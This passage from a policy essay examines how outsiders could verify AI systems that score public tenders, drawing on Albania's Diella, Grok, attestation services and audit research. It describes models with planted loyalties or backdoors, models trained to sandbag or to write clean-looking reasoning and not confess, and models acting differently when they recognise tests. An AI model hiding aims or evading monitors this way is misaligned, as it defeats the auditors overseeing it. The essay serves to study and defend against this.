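where P is the probability that the base model assigns to exactly that answer. A positive result means that the hostile heading makes the answer more likely. A single answer says very little, so Amram added up the results for 30.

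The method scored one batch of 30 answers from the secretly hostile assistant and one from the ordinary assistant, and it gave the hostile batch the higher total 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Amram asked the assistant model itself to tell the two apart, it was right 36% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right 48%. The method worked nearly as well with a base model from a different company as with the assistant's own.

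This could help the road builder, because it requires neither the weights nor the ministry's permission. Thirty losing bidders could pool their rejection letters and run the written reasons through a public base model. But they would have to guess the hidden aim before they could write the heading, and they would need letters from an honest system for comparison to know how high a total would be suspicious.

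Amram worked alone, with models of about 7 billion weights, and the hostile aim came from a hidden instruction rather than training. Using nothing but 30 number sequences from each assistant, the method could nearly always distinguish one instructed to love owls from one instructed to love trains, but it could not distinguish a secret wish to harm the user from a secret wish to befriend them. If a ministry published scores without reasons, the method might therefore have too little evidence to detect a hidden aim.

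### Reading the training data

Lamerton and Roger's most successful detection method worked without examining the models. When they mixed the rigged conversations with ordinary ones, so that they made up only 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the training data, the loyalty still appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of the conversations meant to trigger it. Even when the auditors knew which politician was involved, none of the prepared techniques revealed the loyalty in more than 3.3% of answers.

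An AI monitor then read 100 random conversations from each mixture and rated how concerning each one was as training data. At the highest share of rigged data, 5 of the 7 conversations with the top rating were rigged, compared with 3 of 5 at the middle share and 1 of 3 at the lowest.

The proportion of top-rated conversations that were rigged fell steeply because there were fewer rigged ones to find, while the monitor gave its top rating to two innocent conversations in every sample. On average, 100 conversations would contain about 12, 6 and 3 rigged ones, so the monitor caught roughly two in five throughout.

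A monitor with those rates would help an auditor check the ministry's 52,000 fine-tuning examples. IAPS cites research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. If 250 of the ministry's examples were rigged, the monitor would flag about 100 of them, along with some 1,100 harmless ones. At a minute each, an auditor could read the flagged examples in about 20 hours, compared with about 870 hours for the whole set. Missing the other 150 would hardly matter, because one confirmed case would be enough to start an investigation.

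However, the rates come from a handful of conversations that encouraged political violence, which any monitor should flag. A practice tender with a score of 81 instead of 75 does not look concerning, so the audit office would have to give its monitor a different task, such as rescoring every practice tender by the published rules and listing the firms and phrases that went with the largest differences.

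Some rigged data may still look harmless. Amram describes earlier research in which a model told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to love owls too. A ministry could use a biased model to write its practice examples and pass on the bias even if every score were correct. Lamerton and Roger accept that such methods might defeat their monitor. Auditors would then need to know where each example came from as well as what it contains, and IAPS recommends that developers keep auditable records of this.

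Examining the training data seems to be auditors' best method for finding a planted bias, but it works only if they have the real data. A ministry that had planted a bias would hand over a clean dataset instead. An exact replay of the fine-tuning, or attested training on a trustworthy machine, would expose the switch. Proof of training doesn't reveal bias by itself, but it would let auditors confirm that they are examining the data the model was trained on.

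### A model that looked up its owner's views

Researchers created all of these hidden aims. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026) also report a real case, in which a deployed frontier model systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was xAI's Grok 4, and the person was the company's owner, Elon Musk.

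In the days after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the programmer Willison asked the model for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians (Willison 2025, *Grok*). Grok searched the web for Musk's stance and X for his posts, noted that his views could provide context, and answered "Israel". Willison got this result on his first attempt and had seen two other people's examples. The Decoder (2025) reported similar searches on abortion and immigration in the same period.

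"Systematically" is probably too strong. In one case Willison had seen, Grok looked for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's views and answered "Palestine". When he asked whom "one" should support, it ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. These individual examples don't show how often Grok consulted Musk's views.

They also don't show that anyone intended it. Grok readily repeated its system prompt, which told it to look for sources representing all sides and didn't mention Musk. Willison guessed that the model knew who owned xAI and reasoned from there. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later, saying that Grok had looked for the company's or Musk's opinions to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and promised a fix to the model itself. Unless xAI's account is false, nobody deliberately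 gave Grok a secret loyalty.

For the tender office, an accident of this kind may be more likely than a plot. A model prompted to work for the ministry might infer what the minister would like, especially if it can search the news. Attestation wouldn't reveal this, since the weights and the prompt would both be the approved ones. An auditor could look for it by running the same tenders with a different ministry's name in the prompt, or with search switched off, and comparing the scores.

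### Reasoning traces and recognisable tests

Willison could watch Grok search for Musk's views because the service displays a reasoning trace, the text that a model writes while it works towards an answer. A tender office could require its model to write a trace for every score, and could keep the traces for the auditor. The traces would be good evidence of anything the model had to look up or work out step by step.

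A bias that came from training may not appear in a model's reasoning trace. Taylor and colleagues note that they trained their models to underperform directly, so the models couldn't be caught through their reasoning. A model trained to add six points for a certain phrase could add the points and then write a paragraph about the quality of the bid without mentioning the phrase. In Lamerton and Roger's audits, starting a private scratchpad for the model revealed nothing about any of the models, even when the auditor knew the politician. This is weak evidence about reasoning traces in general, because the auditors invented the scratchpad and the models didn't normally use one.

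Taylor and colleagues think that models that do reason about their deception may be easier to catch, or harder if they adapt to the auditor. A ministry could also train a model to produce harmless-looking reasoning traces, as Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess. Auditors should therefore treat an incriminating trace as a strong lead but give little weight to a clean one.

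Models may also behave better when they can tell that they are being tested. Taylor and colleagues cite research showing that leading models can recognise evaluations and act differently in them. Lamerton and Roger's instructions to auditors list the conditions that triggered the model's loyalty, including evidence that the situation was real and that the user was not a researcher probing the model.

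A general assistant is hard to test without its noticing, because convincing details of a user's life are hard to invent. A model that evaluates tenders is easier to test. The auditor can take last year's real tenders, swap the names of two bidders, and run them with the same prompt and settings. A model with fixed weights can react only to the text it receives, and this text differs from a real tender only in the names. Invented tenders might contain round prices or bland company names that reveal the test.

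The ministry knows about the audit even if the model does not detect it, and could put a different model into service. Even a perfect audit therefore applies to the road builder's score only if attestation or a proof shows that the audited file produced that score, as in the Attestable Audits prototype.

If the law makes the ministry keep the weights and the training data, auditors who find nothing this year can return with better tools and use the published hash to check that they have the same files. A bias that nobody could detect when the cousin won the contract might still be found while the road is being built.

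## What governments and companies have offered so far

Albania has made the best-known promise that an AI will make public contracts honest. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella, an AI assistant on the state's online services website, would join his new cabinet. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) describes Diella's main task as assessing each tender independently and objectively, and quotes Rama's aim of making Albania "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption".

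A week later, Diella's avatar gave a three-minute speech to parliament on two large screens. It said Diella was there to help people, not to replace them, which was a more modest claim than Rama's. Semini (2025), in *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, reports that opposition members banged on their tables until the speaker cut the session short after 25 minutes. They believed the government would use Diella to hide corruption, but did not explain how. They boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament.

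### Diella's undefined job

In September 2026, a year after the vote, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network concluded that it was still unclear what Diella did in tenders, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). The head of Albania's procurement agency told the network that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished drafting its technical specifications. Those are presumably instructions to engineers about what to build, but a bidder would need a document that sets out how the AI should treat a tender.

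The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) runs Diella, which it developed with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. The government never named a person legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the main opposition party has asked the Constitutional Court who is responsible. One digital expert in Tirana called Diella a standard electronic service with a human face and a name. Another told DW there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker.

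The law does not settle the matter either. Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, lists four uses of AI that amendments to the procurement law allowed in 2024:

- drafting the documents that open a competition
- supporting electronic auctions and similar purchasing systems
- freezing and unfreezing a competition when somebody complains
- monitoring contracts

The list does not include scoring tenders. The amendments also don't say how the state will monitor the AI or which institution is liable when something goes wrong. In May 2026, Brojka believed that AKSHI would buy a different AI for tenders, so even a perfect audit of Diella might not cover the system that scores them. AKSHI had not answered Brojka's questions.

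Rama has since presented a new model of centralised procurement, on 17 November 2026 according to Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026). Its AI will analyse risk and prepare documentation, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. Rama also announced a second AI, Gjoni, which will handle a range of procurement processes alongside Diella. In an undated notice from the Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister's target for bringing AI into procurement is the autumn of the following year, probably 2027.

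Systems that prepare tender documents or analyse risk could settle a contest before anyone scores the bids. Whoever drafts the documents can require ten years' experience with a particular kind of asphalt, which perhaps only a favoured firm has. A risk analysis can lead inspectors to check one bidder and not another. A bidder would therefore need evidence about these systems as well as the one that chooses winners.

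### What "auditable" could mean

The Albanian government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable. In November, Rama said in Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* that the process "will not be closed off on Diella's screen" and that anyone with concerns will be able to check it by hand. He expects that, for a time, losing bidders will want to examine every page.

That right could be valuable because a person reading the file can judge whether the reasons for a losing bidder's quality score make sense, which cryptography can't check. Where the rules award points for price by a formula, the bidder can also redo the arithmetic. However, the bidder would need the rival's file as well as its own, and Rama did not say whether the right covers the rival's file. The file also wouldn't show which model had produced it, or whether an official had run the model five times and kept one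 result.

The plan also makes checking harder, because businesses will no longer have to gather documents to submit a bid. Diella will instead manage each firm's information in a virtual file. This saves work for honest firms but leaves bidders without their own copy to compare with the ministry's record. Each bidder should therefore receive a signed copy of its file as it stood when the competition closed.

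None of these accounts mentions a published hash, a hardware report, a training record or a log of the AI's decisions. On the evidence so far, outsiders can check the final step, the award, through contract records and the courts, and they have been promised manual checks on the steps before it. For the steps that involve the model, they still have to trust the government.

### The agency under investigation

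That trust is harder to give because prosecutors are investigating AKSHI, the agency that built Diella. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) relays findings by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. They have charged the director and deputy director with violating procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, and have also charged two technology company owners.

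By mid-August 2026, prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused, and the investigation was still open. The tenders in question did not include Diella's own development. A month later, ABC Color reported no sign that anyone had used Diella's platform for wrongdoing.

The case still matters for verification because AKSHI runs Diella and, if Brojka is right, will buy the AI for tenders. AKSHI, which Tirana Times describes as an office under the prime minister's authority, would then naturally keep the weights, logs and signing keys. If the allegations are true, some of the people in charge of this evidence were willing to rig tenders.

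Prosecutors suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Rama's manual checks, like any re-runs that losing bidders can request, work only if those bidders dare to ask for them. Letting bidders complain anonymously might help.

### Grok's published prompts

xAI has gone further than Albania on one link, the system prompt. In May 2025, its chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. xAI said somebody had changed the prompt without authorisation, telling Grok to give a particular answer on a political subject. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, review prompt changes more strictly, and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

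Anyone can now read the instructions xAI publishes on GitHub and compare versions. If a ministry published the prompt it was using, every bidder could see a line favouring twelve named firms. But publication alone can't show that the published prompt is the one in use. xAI controls both the public copy and the servers, so it could run one text while displaying another, and GitHub would record only changes to the displayed one.

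Outsiders can check indirectly by asking Grok to repeat its instructions, which it readily did when Willison tried in July 2025. If the reply contains a line missing from the public copy, they have good reason to ask questions. A matching reply is much weaker evidence, because an operator can tell a model to hide part of its prompt, and models sometimes reproduce text inaccurately. Outsiders could also give the published prompt to the same model through xAI's API and compare its answers with the chatbot's. But xAI runs the API too, and a hidden instruction about one rare subject would probably not affect the answers they compared.

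Nobody outside xAI could confirm that the published prompt was the one running. Publication also didn't prevent the antisemitic posts that Chan describes, which came two months later. But it does make a later leak more damaging, because if an employee reveals a different prompt, the company can't claim that it never said what the prompt was. A ministry that published its prompt would take the same risk.

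### Phones that check the server

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Before sending a request, the phone obtains signed measurements of the server's software and compares them with a transparency log that Apple publishes. If the software isn't in the log, the phone doesn't send the data. Apple also releases the logged software images so that researchers can inspect them, along with tools for running a version of the system on a Mac.

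This design is unusually practical because the phone does the checking and the user needs no expertise. Apple would also take a risk by preparing a special software image for one person, since the image would have to appear in the log. But Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the service, so a user relies on one company at nearly every step. That is reasonable for someone who already trusts Apple to make the phone, but a bidder has no such relationship with a ministry.

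Apple promises privacy by saying that the attested software will use a request only to answer it, then delete it, and that not even Apple's staff will be able to read it. Attestation identifies the model only to the extent that the measured software contains the weights or checks their hash. The user also has no rulebook to judge an answer against. A tender office must keep the kind of records that Apple promises to delete.

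Google and Meta introduced comparable services in 2025. Google's Private AI Compute runs its Gemini models on the company's own chips, and a user's device verifies the server before connecting. Google had an outside security firm, NCC Group, assess the system. Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users ask an AI to summarise messages, and Meta says it cannot read those messages. The service uses protected hardware from AMD and Nvidia. Meta planned to have a third party keep the ledger of approved software hashes, which would address the conflict of interest that Bicakci saw in an agency keeping its own records. Both companies promise confidentiality but not that a model will decide cases by a published rule.

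### A rented model with a certificate

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells a service closer to what a ministry would use. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes how a customer rents a model on protected processors and GPUs over an encrypted connection. A proxy, a small program on the customer's side, checks the machine before sending it anything. Cohere says the code inside the protected machine is open and that anyone can rebuild it and get the same measurements. It publishes the approved measurements as signed releases. On AMD machines, the proxy accepts a release only if its signature is valid and tied to a public log.

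The measurements cover the firmware, the core of the operating system, the software that runs the model, the rules for what the machine may load, and the GPU's firmware and driver. Cohere's list does not include the model's weights. The measured software might check the weights when it loads them, and because the code is open, an expert could find out. Until someone does, a passing check shows which software is running and that the data is protected, but not necessarily which model is answering.

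Renting such a service would at least move the chips out of the ministry's own building. Cohere says in its documentation that the host can't forge measurements, but the attacks by Chuang and colleagues show that this claim is too strong when the host has physical access to the hardware.

The bigger problem is that Cohere built the checks for its customer, which here is the ministry. Every response comes with a certificate that the customer's software can examine, but whether a losing bidder could rely on it depends on the type of processor. On Intel machines, an Intel service checks the hardware and signs a token that others could verify later. On AMD machines, the customer's own proxy checks the hardware and signs the result with a key that exists only while the proxy is running. Cohere describes this result as a record of the proxy's own appraisal. If the ministry runs the proxy, the bidder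 would again have to take the ministry's word, unless the ministry also kept the raw hardware evidence.

The certificate also describes the environment but not the content of a request. If the ministry sends its scoring instructions with each tender, it can add the line about the twelve firms to those instructions. To detect this, a bidder would also need a record like the one in Bicakci's design for research grants.

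The table shows what an outsider can check at each of the six links.

| Link | Diella | Grok | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Cohere's encrypted service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification text | No scoring rules reported | Published prompts contain some of the rules | Public promises about privacy | Left to the customer |
| Training | Nothing reported | Not covered by the published prompts | Not covered by the phone's check | Not covered by the certificate |
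| Weights | Nothing reported | No proof of which model answered | Covered only if the measured software includes or checks them | Not on the list of measured items |
| Running software and system prompt | Nothing reported | Prompt is readable, but nobody can confirm it is in use | Phone checks the software against a public log | Customer checks the software; its own prompt is outside the check |
| Output in one case | A promise of manual checks | No receipt linking an answer to the prompt | Answer comes from a checked server, which deletes the request | Certificate for the environment, not for the text |
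| Act of the state | Contract records and courts | Does not apply | Does not apply | Depends on the customer |

### What the large cloud services expose

Most governments would probably rent a model from one of the biggest providers. *Beyond Training*, a survey Ansari published in September 2026, examines what four of them offer: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock. It rates twenty ways of governing AI in use, seven of which concern verification. A rating of "deployable" means that a major provider already has some commercial version in production, not that the version would withstand a dishonest operator.

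| Verification method | Ansari's rating | What the providers offered in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attested running of the model | Near-term | Nothing through the services that customers use to query models |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | Requires research | Nothing |
| Certificate tying an answer to its input and weights | Requires research | Nothing |
| Signatures on reasoning and on requests to other software | Deployable | Anthropic and Google sign some of this material, mainly so that their own systems can recognise it later |
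| Reports of capability tests | Deployable | Unsigned test results |
| Records of retrieved sources | Deployable | Citations written by the model, with no protection against tampering |
| Readable reasoning | Deployable | Full text, a summary or only a signature, depending on the provider and settings |

No provider offers, through its model service, any of the three methods that would let an outsider check which model answered. The other four methods are each offered by at least one provider, but they depend on the provider's honesty or on the model's reasoning accurately describing how it reached the answer.

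Much of the technology for attestation is already available. Google and Amazon rent out protected machines, and Nvidia's chips support protected computation, but none of the four providers surveyed gives the resulting evidence to people who query its models. Ansari attributes this to product decisions rather than missing technology, and thinks providers could supply the evidence within two or three years if a regulator required it. Cohere, which was not in the survey, already sells such a service, which supports that view.

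The survey leaves out Microsoft's version of OpenAI's service, which Ansari expected to differ little from OpenAI's own. That omission matters for Albania, which used both companies' technology for Diella. The evidence on providers dates from May 2026, before Attestable and Anthropic announced faster proof systems, so the rating for zero-knowledge proofs may already be too pessimistic. Ansari assigned all twenty ratings alone. A second person checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

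Ansari also assessed how well each of the twenty methods would hold up against different opponents, from an ordinary user to a state that runs the model itself. None was adequate against a highly capable state operator. This fits the evidence from hardware attacks, though a tender office in a small country may be far less skilled than the operators Ansari had in mind.

Ansari surveyed companies, so the results can't show whether any government has published attestation evidence for an AI that makes decisions. Albania, the most prominent candidate, does not appear to have done so. It could still ask for such evidence at little cost because it is only now specifying its tender system. Once the system is in service, the government would have to pay for changes that it could have made a condition of the sale. Brojka urges the procurement agency to insist on a model whose workings it can explain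 and on openness from the supplier. The contract could also require attested execution, a hash of the weights and a signed receipt for every bidder.

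## Whether verification binds the ruler

Suppose the ministry buys all the verification that Albania has not yet asked for. The weights match the hash in the gazette, every score comes with a valid proof, and the road builder can check its score of 71 on a laptop. The minister can still give the road contract to his cousin, either at a step the proof doesn't cover or openly, if nobody will stop him.

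In nuclear arms control, seeing a breach and punishing it are separate jobs. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects, then refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* keeps this division for AI treaties, so verification only identifies the party that broke a rule. For a ruler deciding whether to cheat, both jobs matter:

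expected penalty = P(someone sees the breach) × P(someone acts on it) × size of the penalty

Suppose the cousin's contract is worth €2 million to the minister, and losing office would be as bad for him as losing €20 million. Without verification, outsiders might notice 5% of such favours, and the courts might act on half of those. The expected penalty is €0.5 million, so the minister gains by cheating. If verification raises the chance that outsiders notice to 95%, the expected penalty rises to €9.5 million. But if the courts act on only one in twenty of the favours noticed, the expected penalty is only €0.95 million, and he still gains by cheating even though outsiders will almost certainly notice.

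### Six ways round a verified system

| What the ruler does | What would make it visible | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a new specification with 20 points for "local presence" | A public log of every version, and a delay before a new one applies | The legislature or a court, during the delay |
| Chooses the inputs, such as the three invented late bridges | Entries signed by the keeper of each database and copied to the bidder | A court or audit office that can correct the record |
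| Decides the case elsewhere, by calling the road an emergency | A comparison of all public payments with the log of AI decisions | A treasury that can refuse to pay |
| Ignores the output and signs with the second-placed firm | A comparison of the contract register with the log | A court that can cancel the contract |
| Controls the reference values and approves software with the line about twelve firms | Source code that outsiders can rebuild, and approval keys split among rivals | The other keyholders, by refusing to sign |
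| Switches the system off in the week of the tender | A gap in the log | Whoever can block awards while it is off |

A new specification may be legal, since governments have to be able to change their rules. Delaying each change by 90 days, and judging bids under the version in force when the competition opened, would stop the minister from rewriting the rules for bids he has already read. The delay would also give opponents time to object, but that helps only if a court or parliament will hear them. Genuine fixes would have to wait too, unless several parties could agree to speed one up.

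The ruler's easiest way to evade verification is probably to decide cases outside the system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes checking the activities that a party declares from checking that it has declared all of them, and notes that a cheat will exploit whichever check is weaker. A proof for each of the 100,000 scores covers only declared decisions. If the ministry funds a road without entering it into the system, there is no score or proof to check, so somebody has to notice the spending.

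### Contracts that are void without a proof

The law could void any award made without a valid proof. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) presents a software version of such a rule for autonomous AI agents. The rule is modelled on how institutions control dangerous drugs. A doctor can reason however she likes, but the prescription needs a patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, each confirmed by a different authority.

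In the software, the agent first declares its proposed action and receives a random identifier. It collects a signed statement from each authority, and every statement carries that identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse it for another action. A gatekeeper program checks the signatures, applies a fixed rule and records the decision in a log that outsiders can recheck. The gatekeeper refuses by default. A permitted action produces a signed receipt, which the rule for a later action can require.

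In the tender office, the "agent" would be the ministry itself. To award the road contract, it would need a signed statement that both bids arrived before the deadline, another that the winner holds a builder's licence, and a proof that the approved model ranked the winner first. The treasury would pay only when shown the receipt for the award. The minister could then no longer quietly ignore the model's output, and switching the system off would stop all awards instead of returning the choice to him.

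Salfeld-Nebgen built a proof of concept and illustrated it with prescriptions and software releases, so the design has not been tested against a hostile government. The gatekeeper can confirm that an authority signed a statement, but not that the statement is true. It controls only listed actions, so a minister who gets emergency repairs taken off the list can again use them to bypass it. Governments do need an emergency route, because a bridge may collapse while the system is down. A cap on each contract's value and a second signature from outside the ministry would make that route less attractive.

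"Void" is also only a legal status until someone enforces it. If the treasury pays without a receipt, the road builder has to sue, and the cousin may have paved half the road by the time the builder wins.

### Elections and the paper record

Election officials have long had to defend results produced by software that voters can't inspect. In 2006, Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack of the US standards institute NIST proposed a principle called software independence. A voting system satisfies it if an undetected software fault can't cause an undetectable change in the result. Officials can then use imperfect software because they have another way to find out who won.

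Election officials usually use paper ballots to check the reported result. Voters mark a ballot by hand, or check a printed one, before a scanner counts it, and officials keep the ballots under guard. In a risk-limiting audit, officials compare a random sample of the ballots with the reported result. They choose a risk limit, say 5%, which is the greatest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong winner.

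In one common method, auditors start with the number 1 and update it with each ballot they sample. If the scanners gave the winner 55% of the votes in a two-way race, each ballot for the winner multiplies the number by 0.55/0.5, or 1.1, and each ballot for the loser by 0.45/0.5, or 0.9. The auditors stop when the number reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the 5% risk limit. If the reported winner really lost or tied, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. If the number stays too low, they count every ballot by hand, and where the law provides for it, that count replaces the scanners' result.

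When the reported shares are accurate, this takes about 600 ballots on average, whether one million people voted or ten million. For a result of 51% to 49%, it takes about 15,000.

A tender office can't copy the sampling directly. A sample works for an election because the result is the sum of many equal votes. The road contract depends on two scores, 71 and 74, so the auditor has to check both completely.

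The principle applies well to the points for price and delivery record. If the ministry opens the bids in public and takes the delivery records from a register the firms have checked, a wrong number would be visible whatever software produced it.

The 25 points for quality have no equivalent of the paper ballot. Re-running the model shows which score it gives, but no record contains the score the bid deserved. The closest substitute may be to have experts score a random sample of tenders with the firms' names removed. An auditor could then look for firms that the AI consistently rates higher than the experts do.

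A single disagreement would mean little, because experts disagree with each other too. Suppose the AI's scores and the panel's typically differ by five points in either direction. Over 40 tenders from one firm, chance would shift the average difference by only about 0.8 points, so if the AI scored the firm six points higher than the panel on average, that would be strong evidence of bias. Over three tenders, chance could easily shift the average by 2.9 points. If 2,000 firms each submitted three tenders, nearly 40 would show a six-point advantage by chance. The panel could therefore expose a habit of favouring the cousin's firm, but would probably miss three rigged contracts.

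The law could go further and make the panel's ranking final whenever a loser challenges a contest, as it can make the hand count final in an election. The panel would then decide the right answer rather than discover it. The losing bidder would still get a result that didn't depend on the ministry's software, but someone would also have a reason to bribe the panel.

### Rivals who hold the keys

A different remedy, drawn from arms control, is to give the parties that distrust each other a share of the controls. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor could sign claims about the chip's work or block work that breaks agreed rules. Opening the enclosure would erase the processor's keys. Changing the rules could require signatures from several states, so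 even the most powerful of them could not easily abandon the agreement alone.

The proposal also includes "binding commitments", rules that a chip's owner accepts voluntarily and can't remove for a fixed period. Others can verify that the rules are in place. A ministry could commit to running only approved software on its scoring machines until the next election.

Inside a country, five parties might each hold a key for approving new software: the ministry, the audit office, the largest opposition party, the builders' association and a university. If any three could approve a change, the minister would need two other keyholders to agree. If the rule required four, he would need three others, but any two keyholders could then block an urgent security repair. As with shared custody of the machines, neither rule helps if the ruler chooses the keyholders.

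The designers acknowledge several ways around verification. A state that can make chips could gradually leave the agreement by making ordinary ones, and a ministry could buy an ordinary server. The sealed processor also can't detect what people do with a result after it leaves the chip, so it couldn't stop the minister from ignoring a score. Limiting future rule changes would require a permanent layer of software and a precise language for describing forbidden rules, which the designers consider unlikely to work in early versions. Even if it did work, they see "little guarantee" that those who set the rules would restrict themselves.

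The designers expect mutual fear to restrain states. In their simple model, an agreement holds if a state that defects has at most a 75% chance of winning the race for dominance, racing carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning isn't worth much more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power. By a rough calculation, those figures are close to the limit. If the existing balance is worth 1 and both defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing, defecting is worth about 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or 1.01, which is almost the same as keeping the agreement.

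A minister's calculation differs from that of a state dealing with another state, because if the agreement breaks down, he faces a road builder with a lawyer rather than a state with its own AI and army.

### Six layers for a small office

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* doesn't rely on any one technique. It describes six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself:

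- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

A stolen signing key would defeat the first layer, but it would not stop an engineer from talking to an inspector. The three layers that depend on people need little new technology, but the hardware layers still have unsolved problems, and someone could probably evade them today. The framework comes from a working paper that had not gone through formal peer review, and it concerns thousands of chips running for months.

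A tender office uses only a handful of chips, so the computation used to rig a score could fall within a power meter's margin of error. The small scale also weakens the human layers of verification. Whistleblowing works best when a violation needs many accomplices, but once a model has replaced the procurement officers, two people might be enough to alter three scores.

The framework's advice on what to do after an inspection is more useful to the tender office. When the evidence is ambiguous, the verifier can ask for an explanation, investigate a particular point, demand a temporary pause, or impose a partial penalty. A court could likewise freeze one competition for two weeks instead of choosing between accepting the award and accusing the minister of a crime. A party that refuses to cooperate can be in breach for that reason alone, so the inspectors don't have to prove what it was hiding.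 To prevent abuse, the framework suggests that several parties approve any enforcement action. That safeguard is worth copying, since a government could use verification to shut out honest bidders it disliked.

### A tester who can shape the model

Testing by the state has an additional problem when the model is suspected of favouring the ruler. US agencies have good reason to catch a model that favours its developer or a foreign power, but not one that favours the president. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the access these agencies use to check a model for hidden loyalties also lets them influence how it behaves, because the company knows that its government business depends on their judgement.

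The foundation wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive, perhaps inside the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. In a differently worded version of the proposal, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman suggest reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress on technical questions. The evaluator would test the models that government uses and the commercial ones that many officials rely on, and report to Congress and, where possible, the public.

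Independent researchers could start testing commercial models without waiting for a law. If outside testing became normal, a later decision to exclude the testers would attract attention. Companies might welcome the testing, since a company under pressure to plant a loyalty in its model could answer that somebody would find it. That answer is too confident at present, because auditors have often missed planted loyalties, and tests of a public model reveal little about a special version made for government. The argument that companies have a reason to welcome testing doesn't depend on either point, however.

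Moving the evaluator to the legislature helps less when the ruler's party controls it. Each of the bodies that might check the ministry has a different weakness:

| Body | What it can do with evidence of a breach | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Cancel the award and order the ministry to open its records | They are slow, they need someone with the right to sue, and the ruler may appoint the judges |
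| Legislature | Change the law, withhold money and employ its own testers | The ruler's party may have a majority |
| Opposition parties | Publicise the breach and refuse to sign a software update | They have little access, and an interest in accusing the government even when it is honest |
| Foreign bodies | Withhold loans or aid, and keep copies of the evidence abroad | They have their own interests, and the ruler can call them interference |

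It makes sense to give opposition parties access to the evidence and leave the verdict to the courts, because the opposition has the strongest motive to look for breaches and courts usually have the clearest power to undo them. Mathematical evidence suits this division because a judge can accept that two hashes differ without trusting the opposition. A foreign lender can be a useful backup, since it can stop paying for a project such as a road even if every domestic judge depends on the ruler for his job.

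### The auditor commitments of 2026

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive their reports.

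The outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length. The quoted commitments list cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas for the controls to cover, and add that models should not hack into systems. They don't mention models that make decisions for governments, or hidden loyalties to officials. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method.

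Anthropic has since gone further than the accord required. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, would receive access similar to an employee's and publish its results. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access still need permission to publish. Some experts worry that the companies choose their own evaluators.

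OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

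None of this would answer the road builder's question. METR can't see customers' data, so if a ministry rented Anthropic's model, METR would presumably not see the ministry's prompts or scores. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions. But if a developer had planted a loyalty in a model to please a government, the model would be doing what its developer intended.

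Evaluators could still look for such loyalties, especially where they can see training data, as Apollo will at OpenAI. A government that wanted evaluations to cover its own use could write the same rights of access and publication into its contract and let someone else choose the evaluator.

### What the ruler gives up

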